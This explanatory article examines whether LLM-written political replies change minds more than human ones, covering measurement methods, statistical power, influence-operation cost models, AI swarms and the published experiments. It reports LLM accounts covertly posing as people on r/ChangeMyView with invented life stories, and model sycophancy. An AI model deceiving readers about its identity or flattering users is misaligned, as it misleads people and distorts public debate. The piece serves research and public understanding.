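# Do political replies written by language models change readers' minds more than replies written by people?

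## What a persuasive reply is and how researchers measure one

A persuasive reply is a comment that answers another person's post or comment and is meant to persuade readers for or against a claim or policy. Such replies are common under political posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, and until recently a person had to write each one. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. It can write a fluent reply in seconds, at almost no cost, when given a post and an instruction to argue against it.

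An *LLM reply* is any reply whose text a language model produced, whoever posted it. An *LLM-assisted reply* is one that a person posts after using a model to draft or edit it. Such text may appear with a label disclosing that a model wrote it, come from an account that poses as a person, or come from a real user who wanted help with the wording. Much of the worry concerns influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion, often through fake accounts.

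Most research on machine persuasion has used formats other than replies. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field and found that most studies use one-way messages, where a participant reads a paragraph or an essay and then answers questions. Unlike an essay or a standalone post, a reply responds to a particular text. It can address the original author's reasons, and readers see it next to the text it disputes. It is also short, and usually gets only one attempt to persuade people who didn't ask for it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the participant has agreed to talk and the program can answer each objection as it comes up, so results from such conversations may not carry over to replies.

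Most of those people do not respond. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, surveyed about 3,900 Americans, and 86 per cent said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. The same researchers ran posts for a racial justice organisation as Facebook advertisements that reached about a million people. Roughly one in 5,000 reacted, commented or shared. Advertisements probably draw less response than a friend's post would, but the share of people who stay silent is clearly very large.

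### Whose mind might change

A reply's most obvious target is the author of the original post, who has publicly taken a stance (a position for or against something) and has reasons for it. A reply may also persuade bystanders, who read the exchange without joining it. There are so many of them that a campaign might care about a shift in their views too small for any one reader to notice. The reply may also persuade the person who posts it, since someone who lets a model draft an argument may come to believe it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a model's autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' private opinions along with their text.

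A result for one of these people can't be assumed to hold for the others. An author may keep their view while onlookers quietly change theirs, or may concede a point that no onlooker cared about.

### What researchers count as success

The most direct measure of persuasion is attitude change, the difference a message makes to a person's rating of a policy or claim. Many studies use a five- or seven-point scale, and others use a scale from 0 to 100. Bai and colleagues measured each participant's support for a smoking ban by averaging five items, each rated from 0 to 100. They chose the finer scale because they expected small effects.

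On Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, explaining how it did so. The *persuasive rate* is the share of comments that earn a delta. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) valued the forum because the person whose view was challenged identifies the specific argument that changed it. They also stressed that the setting favours persuasion, since posters say they are open to changing their minds, yet most still keep their view.

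It is unclear how much change a delta represents. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modifications of a view and from concessions that the other side has a point, and warns that a yes-or-no award almost certainly misses smaller shifts. Small shifts do sometimes earn a delta, though. The Next Web (2019) describes a poster who gave one for an argument that touched only a small part of their thinking. The forum's rules, as quoted in the same article, also ask any user whose view has changed to award a delta, whereas Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. Persuasion rates from two studies of the same forum can therefore measure slightly different things.

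Many experiments measure perceived persuasiveness by asking readers how convincing a message seems. *Counterspeech* usually means a reply that answers or discourages hateful speech, but *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) applies the word to replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. That study measured perceived effectiveness with eight seven-point items, four on impact (persuasive, effective, convincing, compelling) and four on qualities such as being logical or true to life. A reader could give a reply top marks on all eight without changing their view of vaccines. A review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), reports that the link between perceived and actual effectiveness is relatively weak.

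The better-liked of two messages can change readers' stances less on average, even if how much a reader likes a message strongly predicts how far that reader will move. It is therefore safer to measure both readers' opinions of a message and their change in stance. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people stated their stance on a topic such as universal basic income, read three comments from peers, stated their stance again, and separately rated how convincing each comment was.

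Engagement covers the views, likes, shares, votes and replies that a post or comment draws. It is easy to collect because platforms record it automatically, but it can suggest that a post is winning support when it is losing it. Donati and Song placed real users' comments beneath their Facebook posts. Comments that opposed the post raised reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent compared with a post that had no comments, and nearly all the extra activity came from people who supported the post. In a companion survey experiment, similar opposing comments moved readers' attitudes away from the post by 0.12 standard deviations and cut the share who donated to the organisation by 5.3 percentage points.

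Finally, researchers can score the stance that a text expresses, often using another language model. This method scales to millions of posts, but it measures the text rather than the writer's beliefs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives the example of a user's joking message to Hillary Clinton's campaign, which scored 0.718 on a scale where 1 is fully in favour. After a language model rewrote the message, it scored 0.984. The publicly expressed opinion had become more favourable to Clinton, though the user's own view may not have changed.

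A reply can score high on engagement and perceived persuasiveness yet have no effect on attitudes, as an invented example shows. A woman posts that her city should scrap its plan to charge drivers who enter the centre. Someone answers with a sharp, funny defence of the charge. The reply gets 400 likes, and readers rate it 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness, mostly because those who enjoyed it already supported the charge. The woman awards no delta. Bystanders' average support for the charge is 50 out of 100 both before and after they read the reply. Tired of the argument, the woman writes "fine, you win", and software that scores her text records a change of stance, though she would answer a survey the same way as before.

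### What a fair comparison needs

Even if bystanders' support had risen to 54, the reply might not have caused the rise. Opinions change over time, and people can answer a question differently the second time they see it. Experimenters therefore add a control group, which sees everything except the persuasive message, and assign people to groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the message or from luck. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment on propaganda in which 47 per cent of those who read a human-written article agreed with its thesis, compared with about 24 per cent of those who read no article. The article therefore raised agreement by about 23 points.

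The choice of control matters more for replies than for essays. Bai and colleagues gave their control group a neutral text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Donati and Song showed theirs the post with no comments, so the measured effect combines the effect of a comment's argument with the effect of there being a comment at all. Participants in their survey spent about 40 per cent longer on posts that had comments, whichever side the comments took, so the presence of comments does have some effect. Donati and Song could separate the two effects because another group saw supportive comments.

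A survey experiment shows paid participants the reply and asks for their views. A field experiment randomly assigns people or posts in an ordinary setting, such as a live platform, where users can scroll past. Donati and Song needed both because they could not measure users' beliefs on Facebook, and the survey could not show how many users would look at the comments. Only 0.29 per cent of the people reached on Facebook expanded the post to where the comments were. The effect they measured on attitudes applies to people who see the comments, who were a small part of that campaign's audience.

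Observational studies analyse replies that people and programs posted outside an experiment, so researchers have to consider what else differs between the two groups. Tan and colleagues found that the first two people to challenge a post on r/ChangeMyView were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, so a program that answers within minutes would look persuasive there even if its arguments were average.

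Whether a language model persuades more than people depends on which people it is compared with. The messages those people write are the *human baseline*. Bai and colleagues recruited laypeople who already favoured the policy, required at least 125 words, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message. Other researchers hire political consultants or use whatever commenters happened to write, as *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) did for its covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView. Such comments can be a weak baseline. Under a typical post, fewer than one in five of the direct comments that Donati and Song collected gave any reason for the position taken, so a model that beats comments like those has beaten people who mostly weren't trying to persuade anyone.

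### A worked example

Suppose researchers show the woman's post about the congestion charge to 3,000 people, randomly assigned to three groups of 1,000. The control group sees the post alone. The second group also sees a human reply in favour of the charge, and the third also sees an LLM reply in favour. Afterwards everyone rates the charge from 0 to 100. The average rating is 50 in the control group, 53 in the human-reply group and 54 in the LLM-reply group.

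Individual ratings vary widely, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the average) of 25 points. The standard error is how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, here 25/√1,000, or about 0.79. The difference between two averages is affected by the variation in both, so its standard error is √(0.79² + 0.79²), or about 1.12.

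A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers ran the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reply against control | 3 | 0.8 to 5.2 | about 1,100 |
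| LLM reply against control | 4 | 1.8 to 6.2 | about 600 |
| LLM reply against human reply | 1 | −1.2 to 3.2 | about 9,800 |

The interval for the LLM reply's effect relative to the control group is entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the reply persuades readers. There is also good evidence that the human reply does. But there is very little evidence that the LLM reply persuades more than the human reply, because the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points in favor of the human reply to 3.2 points in favor of the LLM reply.

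The table's last column gives the group size an experiment needs for an 80 per cent chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, if the true difference is the one listed. That size is roughly 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². Because the difference is squared, detecting one a quarter as large requires sixteen times as many people.

Smaller studies can mislead here. With 500 people in each group and the same averages, the interval for the LLM reply's effect relative to the control group would exclude zero (0.9 to 7.1), while the interval for the human reply would just include it (−0.1 to 6.1). A headline could then report that only the LLM reply was persuasive. But the difference between the two replies would still be one point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1, so the study wouldn't show that either was more persuasive.

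Researchers can use fewer participants if they ask for each person's view beforehand and adjust for it, since most of the variation in ratings comes from opinions people already held. If before and after ratings correlate at 0.9, the remaining standard deviation drops from 25 points to about 11. Detecting the one-point gap would then take 1,900 people in each group, though the sixteen-to-one ratio would stay the same.

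Bai and colleagues used this adjustment in a first study of 1,203 people, divided among four groups. Messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised support for a smoking ban by 3.62 points over the control group (interval 1.92 to 5.32), and laypeople's messages raised it by 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05). In a direct comparison, GPT-3's messages raised support by 0.26 points more than laypeople's (−1.60 to 2.12). This is fair evidence against a large gap, but it is compatible with a model advantage of two points, which is more than half the effect of the laypeople's messages, or a human advantage nearly as big.

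They also used 50 messages from the model and 50 from people, while the invented study has only one of each. A study with a single reply on each side could show only that one text was more persuasive than the other, even with a million participants.

To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives a standardised effect size. In the invented study, this is 4/25 = 0.16 for the LLM reply against the control group and 1/25 = 0.04 for the LLM reply against the human one. Hedges' *g* is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) used it to pool twelve comparisons of LLM and human persuasion from seven studies. They found an average *g* of 0.02 in the models' favour,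 statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even on a common scale, the outcomes differ, and they include support for policies, compliance with advice in a quiz, and ratings of how effective a message seemed. On the congestion-charge scale, 0.02 is half a point, and without the adjustment for earlier opinions an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

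## Three readings of the evidence

An average difference close to zero can support three conclusions, and researchers and commentators have defended each. Language models that only match human writers might still be dangerous, because their replies cost almost nothing to produce. They might instead be harmless, because most replies that people write persuade hardly anyone. Or studies that measure whether readers change their minds may miss the main effect, if language models mostly change what political threads are like to read.

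### Cheap, persuasive and hard to spot

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) set out the basic case for worry in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published soon after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that influence operations that flood a discussion with comments usually aim to convince readers that many ordinary people hold an opinion. The comments therefore have to sound as if they come from many different local people. Before language models, operators could pay people to write, which was expensive, and a misused idiom could give the writers away. They could also have automated accounts repeat the same text, but those accounts were easy to detect. A language model can make the same point in thousands of ways, so a small group can look like a large one.

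Goldstein and colleagues also calculate when a model saves money. If a person earns a wage *w* and writes *h* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*h*. With a model, someone may still have to read the output and discard the bad posts. If a reviewer on the same wage reads *r* posts an hour, a share *p* of them is usable, and each costs *c* to generate, then a usable post costs (*c* + *w*/*r*)/*p*. If *c* is negligible, the model is cheaper whenever *r*/*h* > 1/*p*. Even if only one post in five is usable, the model is cheaper as long as the reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

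At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, a person who writes ten replies an hour costs $2 per reply. A person who reviews 100 model-written replies an hour and keeps one in five costs $1 per usable reply. If 95 in 100 are usable, which is a fair guess for current models, the cost falls to about 21 cents. An operator who skips the review pays only for computing.

Goldstein and colleagues report that in October 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a far weaker model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid health programme. Volunteers could not tell these comments from ones written by people.

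Goldstein and colleagues were cautious about impact because they considered it hard to measure. Earlier campaigns had been held back by a lack of resources, weak messages and quick discovery, and the researchers thought language models might ease these limits. But campaigns also spend money to reach an audience, and cheap text doesn't supply one. The researchers also pointed out that an operation may not need to persuade anybody. It can use crude replies to distract people from an awkward story, or make them doubt that anything they read online is genuine.

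The University of Zurich experiment *Can AI Change Your View?* ran covertly on a live forum, r/ChangeMyView, where LLM accounts posing as people out-persuaded nearly all human users. Many critics called the experiment unethical. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, because the accounts invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and a real propagandist would lie too. Models have improved since then, and Hackenburg (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that they now out-persuade experts, though in conversations rather than comment threads.

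Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn less about single replies than about swarms, groups of AI-controlled personas that imitate ordinary users and act together. The main danger, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, is "synthetic consensus", an illusion of wide agreement that can shift opinions and norms. People reasonably treat agreement as evidence when many others seem to have reached it independently. Newton, in The Debrief, quotes the warning that this independence collapses once "one operator can speak through thousands of masks".

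If that is right, no reply in the swarm has to be very convincing. A reader who is unconvinced by one stranger's defence of a congestion charge may change their mind when thirty people seem to agree with it. But Schroeder and colleagues are making a policy argument, and it is still unclear how much such crowds shift opinion.

### Nobody has to listen

Sceptics mostly accept the experiments. Simon (2026), an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, writes in the essay *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. By persuasion he means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which he distinguishes from manipulation by deceit. A covert reply with an invented life story counts as manipulation under this distinction, but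 it has to compete for attention like any other reply.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make the same point using terms that the political scientist John Zaller introduced in 1992. Voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Experimenters pay people to read, so they measure only acceptance. Campaigns have to pay to reach voters, through advertising, phone banks and canvassing. Including those costs, Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, which are also much easier to scale up. They expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

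Using a language model to write the replies saves only a modest amount because writing was never the main expense. Suppose it costs $6 to get one voter's attention, and one in ten of those voters changes their mind. Persuading one voter then costs $60, even if the text is free.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of chatbots, which first have to draw people into a conversation. A reply avoids some of this expense because it appears under a post that already has an audience. This is probably the best response to Chen and colleagues, but it holds only if people read far enough down to see the reply.

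Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to win it before the door closes. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their views very strongly. The model can write long, coherent paragraphs, and participants trust it by default. Tadepalli doubts that a one-liner from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind.

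Tadepalli asks where the results are if models are so persuasive. In the November 2026 US midterms, one campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7 per cent of the voters answered. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would answer and 170 to 340 would stay for at least an hour. This is good evidence that attention is hard to get, even with a message sent straight to someone's phone.

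Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But the polls would already have counted voters the advertisements won over earlier in the campaign, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also quite different from LLM replies. Tadepalli adds that the covert operations OpenAI has exposed gained almost no real audience, though undetected operations may have done better.

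Linch finds the Reddit experiment realistic but reaches a conclusion close to Tadepalli's. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader in persuasiveness, because its effects in public life seem so small.

### Reach multiplied by effect

Much of this dispute is about the size of the terms in one multiplication:

total change = people reached × share who read × change per reader × how long it lasts

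For a vote on a fixed date, the last term can be the share of the change that is left on that day.

Suppose a campaign for the congestion charge places LLM replies under posts that reach two million people. Of these, 0.3 per cent read the replies, close to the share who opened the comments in Donati and Song's Facebook campaign. A rival campaign's advertisement also reaches two million people but persuades each viewer far less. All the numbers in the table are invented.

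| | LLM replies | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share who read or watch | 0.3% | 60% |
| Change in each of them | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of the change left on voting day | half | half |
| Average shift across everyone reached | 0.006 points | 0.15 points |

The replies move each reader eight times as far as the advertisement moves each viewer, but their total effect is one twenty-fifth as large. The replies' average effect of 0.006 points across two million people is equivalent to 120 people going from complete opposition to complete support, compared with 3,000 people for the advertisement.

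Text is cheap enough that the campaign might match the advertisement by reaching 25 times as many people, but it would need a lot of accounts, and platforms would have to leave them alone. The share of people who read the replies also varies widely. On a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where people come for the comments, it might be 50 per cent, which would raise the average shift to one point, but far fewer than two million people would see the replies there.

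The terms probably affect one another. People who open the comments under a political post may have firmer opinions than paid participants, so the four-point change could be smaller for them. But if the argument about swarms is right and apparent agreement is what persuades readers, the change per reader grows with the number of replies, and an experiment that tests one reply at a time will underestimate a swarm's effect.

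### Changed threads, perhaps unchanged minds

Every term in that multiplication concerns the audience. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is more about what people write with a model's help.

People who argue about politics are usually defending a belief or a group, whereas language models often affirm whatever text a user gives them. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises because developers train the models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to reward agreeable answers. Wang and colleagues reason that someone who asks a model to help answer a post will therefore tend to get a reply that leans towards the post's position. The reply would restate their shared view more strongly if the post came from the user's own side, and concede more than the user would have alone if it came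 from the other side.

Whether a forum becomes more or less divided depends on which of these effects is larger. Wang and colleagues studied millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum and found that reinforcement among allies was much stronger. After ChatGPT's release, liberal and conservative commenters moved further apart in what they wrote, even as their tone became more civil. The researchers attribute the divergence to this reinforcement and rule out the explanation that original content became more persuasive or more extreme.

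A forum could therefore look more polarised even if no reply persuaded anyone, though it is less clear that this happened. Wang and colleagues score a comment's slant by matching its wording to speeches in Congress, and they estimate whether a model helped write it from signs such as length and predictable phrasing. These measures can't show whether people's views changed along with their comments.

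Sycophancy also explains ordinary users' replies better than those of propagandists, who can instruct a model to disagree. This reading still partly overlaps with the worry about swarms, because a thread full of machine-written agreement can mislead readers about what other people think, whether it comes from one operator or from a hundred users who each asked a model for help.

### Where the readings part

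Whether LLM replies are more persuasive than human ones matters less here than one might expect. Goldstein and colleagues' argument requires LLM replies only to be as persuasive as human ones, because they are cheaper to produce, and Simon grants that models are very persuasive. A clear advantage would matter most to a campaign with few readers, which needs each reply to be as persuasive as possible. But if Wang and colleagues are right, many LLM-assisted replies aren't meant to change the poster's mind, since they tend to agree with the post they answer.

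It is also unclear how much the replies' influence depends on readers mistaking a program for a person. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it presented itself as human or as AI. But concealment also helps accounts avoid removal and lets one operator pose as many people. Readers would be unlikely to see a consensus in a thousand replies if each were labeled as written by the same program.

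Test results also may not carry over to live platforms. Tadepalli thinks experiments exaggerate what models can do, because participants have agreed to pay attention. Linch thinks they may also understate it, because ethical rules keep researchers from letting models lie as freely as a propagandist would. Both errors could affect the same experiment, and it is hard to predict which would be larger.

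The remaining disagreement is about how influence grows with the number of replies. If small effects add up, a campaign can gain influence by posting more replies until it runs out of accounts or readers. Extra replies add more than that if apparent agreement is itself persuasive, and less if the same few people keep seeing them or if readers learn to distrust crowded threads.

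## Survey experiments comparing short messages by language models and by people

Survey experiments measure only the change per reader. Several of the earliest used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and were about vaccines and COVID-19.

### Vaccine and pandemic messages

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, had GPT-3 write accurate and false tweets on eleven subjects that attract false claims, including vaccine safety, masks and the flat Earth. They also collected real tweets of both kinds from Twitter, for a total of 220 tweets, 55 of each of the four types. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets were accurate and whether a person or a machine had written them.

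| Type of tweet | Share judged accurate | Share judged human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, by a person | 72% | 67% |
| Accurate, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% |
| False, by a person | 8% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 60% |

GPT-3 had a clear advantage over people when its tweets were accurate. Its false tweets also misled readers more often than false tweets written by people, but only in about three more of every hundred judgements. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text was easier to understand, and the response times are consistent with this. Readers took 21 seconds on average to judge an accurate tweet by GPT-3 and 29 seconds to judge one written by a person, though the tweets were about equally long.

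Respondents could not tell the two sources apart. They judged 63 per cent of the real tweets to be human-written, and the same share of GPT-3's. They were slightly more likely to think a person had written a tweet if it was true. After the quiz, but before they saw their scores, their confidence that they could spot machine text had fallen from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, apparently because they had realised how hard it was.

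Sorting true tweets from false ones is different from being persuaded by them. A respondent who already knew that vaccines don't cause autism would mark a false tweet as false, but that answer wouldn't show how the tweet affects someone less sure. The quiz also made people wary, which a social media feed doesn't do.

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, measured attitudes and used a more demanding human baseline: posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it included nothing about COVID-19. The researchers judged 22 of the model's 92 messages to be accurate, relevant and persuasive in intent without editing. One of the rejected messages warned readers about rubella instead. The researchers compared ten of the 22 with ten CDC posts, and 852 people each read one message.

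Among unvaccinated people, the average attitude to vaccination, on a scale from −4 to 4, was 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC post. The 95 per cent interval for that gap of 0.89 runs from about 0.3 to 1.5. Vaccinated people were near the top of the scale after both the GPT-3 message (3.61) and the CDC post (3.46). In a further experiment with 1,496 people, those who saw no source label again had more favourable attitudes after GPT-3's messages (2.80 against 2.29), though participants rated the messages lower when a label named AI as the author.

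Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the GPT-3 messages left readers more in favor of vaccination than the CDC's did. The reason is less clear because every participant read one kind of message or the other. The GPT-3 messages may have won unvaccinated people over, or the CDC's may have put them off. The comparison was also uneven, because an editor discarded GPT-3's failures but nobody selected the CDC's ten best posts from a larger set.

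Later studies with newer models have mostly asked readers which text they prefer. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (2025), Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues had GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, explain why 1,498 pandemic claims were false. They compared these explanations with articles by professional fact-checkers. Ninety-nine people each read five pairs of articles without knowing that AI had written any of them. About 62 per cent preferred the LLM article for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness.

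The LLM articles, however, scored lower on automated measures of persuasive techniques and expressed certainty. Readers apparently liked the neutral tone and tidy structure that produced those low scores. To keep the pairs equal in length, Zhou and colleagues used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, though the professionals' articles averaged 765. This rules out length as an explanation, but it also excludes the fact-checkers' more thorough work.

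Models may be less useful as editors. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) asked ChatGPT to make six existing vaccination messages "more interesting" at nearly the same length, then showed 138 people each original beside its edited version. On a scale from −5 (original favoured) to 5 (ChatGPT's version favoured), the average was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

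Readers preferred ChatGPT's version of four messages out of six, but the order in which the versions appeared clearly mattered more than who wrote them. ChatGPT's version averaged 0.79 in the four questions where it came first and −1.21 in the two where it came second. If coming first helps both kinds of text equally, averaging the two figures removes the effect of order and leaves −0.21, a slight preference for the originals. Six messages are too few to be confident in that preference.

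### Replies to vaccine misinformation

Those texts were all freestanding rather than replies. *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) describes a system called MisinfoCorrect, which writes replies to individual tweets that spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The claims were that Bill Gates was behind the vaccines for sinister reasons, or that the vaccines contained microchips, caused infertility or altered DNA.

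The researchers first examined 754 replies in which Twitter users disputed the claim in such tweets. Of these, 38 per cent were rude, 76 per cent offered no evidence and 22 per cent never explicitly rejected the claim. One user replied "You are born to speak nothing but lies" to a tweet that called the vaccine gene therapy. A model trained only on these replies would learn to write similar ones, so the researchers also gave 17 students written guidance and had them write 591 polite replies that gave reasons.

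MisinfoCorrect starts from GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and learns by trial and error. It writes a reply, which other programs score for politeness, refutation, evidence, fluency and relevance to the tweet. Training makes replies with a higher weighted sum of these scores more likely. The trained system answered the gene therapy tweet by denying the claim and adding that the vaccine uses mRNA for immunisation. This reply is correct and civil but not very detailed.

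To test MisinfoCorrect, He and colleagues recruited ten people to compare its replies to 50 misinformation tweets with real replies. Two raters judged each pair, without knowing which reply was which, and said which one countered the tweet better. The two raters agreed on 46 pairs. Of those, they preferred MisinfoCorrect in 76 per cent and called 6.5 per cent equal, which works out at 35 wins for MisinfoCorrect, three ties and eight wins for the real reply. If the four disputed pairs count as failures to win, MisinfoCorrect's share falls to 70 per cent.

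The raters' preference doesn't show that the replies changed anyone's beliefs. Nobody asked the raters what they thought of vaccines before or after, and nobody sent the replies to the people who had posted the tweets. The raters were also fluent English speakers who knew about online misinformation, so they were probably judging the quality of the replies as outsiders. They would approve of a polite explanation of mRNA, but it may do nothing to persuade a reader who believes Bill Gates put microchips in the vaccines.

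The human baseline was also very weak. More than a third of real replies were insults or close to it, so a reply could beat them mainly by being polite. DialoGPT, a plainer conversational model that the researchers trained on the same replies, did almost as well as MisinfoCorrect. Where raters agreed, they preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 pairs and DialoGPT in 11, and called 15 equal. So the special training was probably not the main reason for the 76 per cent. Replies by the trained students would have been a much harder test. Still, an LLM reply on Twitter would appear beside the replies people actually post.

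More recent work on corrections comes a little closer to measuring belief. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which an LLM bot sent participants personalised responses about true and false statements. The participants' ratings moved further towards the truth than a control group's, and more of them said they had changed their minds about a statement. This is decent evidence that an individual response can shift beliefs, but because the comparison is with a control group, it doesn't show whether a well-informed person would have done as well.

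Other experiments compare one correction with another. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes one by Sun and Pan with 754 participants. Fact-checks by people and by AI both made participants more willing to share the correction than a simple rebuttal did. Sharing helps a correction reach more people, but people mostly share what they already believe. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* tested corrections about the safety of flu vaccination in pregnancy and found that two-sided corrections, which acknowledge the opposing argument before answering it, had an advantage. The experiment had no group without a correction and did not measure participants' earlier beliefs, so even its best correction may not have changed anyone's mind.

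### Policy messages by laypeople and by consultants

The political experiments are better on this point because they measure support for a policy and compare it with a control group's. Bai and colleagues ran three of them in November and December 2022, with a total of 4,829 Americans. In the first, on the smoking ban, messages from GPT-3 and from laypeople raised support by almost the same amount. The second, with 2,016 participants, tested messages on a more divisive policy, a ban on assault weapons. Messages from GPT-3.5 raised support by 1.81 points out of 100 (interval 0.69 to 2.93), and laypeople's messages by 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47).

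Weighting the two studies by their precision puts the laypeople ahead by about 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.3 points in their favour to 0.7 points in the models' favour. A large advantage for the models is therefore very unlikely, at least for these old models and these two subjects. The third study had no human writers and covered a carbon tax, a bigger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. LLM messages raised support by 3.15 points across the four policies (2.31 to 3.99).

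Bai and colleagues also tested whether human selection makes GPT-3's messages more persuasive. For the smoking ban, 300 people each read five GPT-3 messages and chose the one they thought most persuasive. The chosen messages raised support by 5.04 points, compared with 3.62 for unselected ones. For the weapons ban, the increases were 2.35 and 1.81 points. Across both studies, selection added about 0.9 points, with an interval that barely includes zero (−0.01 to 1.88). If the gain is real, it may partly explain why GPT-3's messages outperformed the CDC's, since researchers had picked the GPT-3 messages by hand. It would also mean that operators who skip human review to save money may end up with less persuasive messages.

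In an exploratory analysis, the LLM messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. Each ten points of earlier support added roughly half a point to the effect, so somebody who started at 80 would move about three points further than somebody who started at 20. Laypeople's messages showed no such pattern. Replies usually go to people on the other side, so an average over all participants may overstate how well the models' replies would persuade them. But the researchers looked at several possible patterns of this kind, and this one needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

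About 94 per cent of participants thought the author was human, whether a model or a layperson had written the message. They rated the supposed writers of the models' messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the laypeople as more distinctive and more likely to tell stories. Laypeople used words such as "I" about once in every 150 words, while the models almost never did. That difference comes from the prompt as much as from the model, because an operator can ask for a personal story, as the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView show.

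Campaigns can hire professionals, so laypeople are a modest standard of comparison. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, therefore asked eight political consultants and GPT-4 to write persuasive messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deporting illegal immigrants. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, either read one message on each subject before answering questions or answered the questions without reading any messages.

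GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by an average of 3.0 points when arguing for the listed claim and 2.4 points when arguing against it. Both averages combine sharply different results. In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive.

| What the message argued | GPT-4's lead over consultants, in points | *p* |
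|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | 6.3 | below 0.001 |
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Deportation is a good solution | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Deportation is not a good solution | −0.1 | 0.95 |

GPT-4 led the consultants by an average of 4.6 points on the right-leaning arguments and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, so the obvious explanation is that they wrote badly for causes they disliked. Hackenburg and colleagues could rule out only that the consultants wrote less for those causes, because their right-leaning and left-leaning messages were about the same length. A Republican consultant might have closed the gap.

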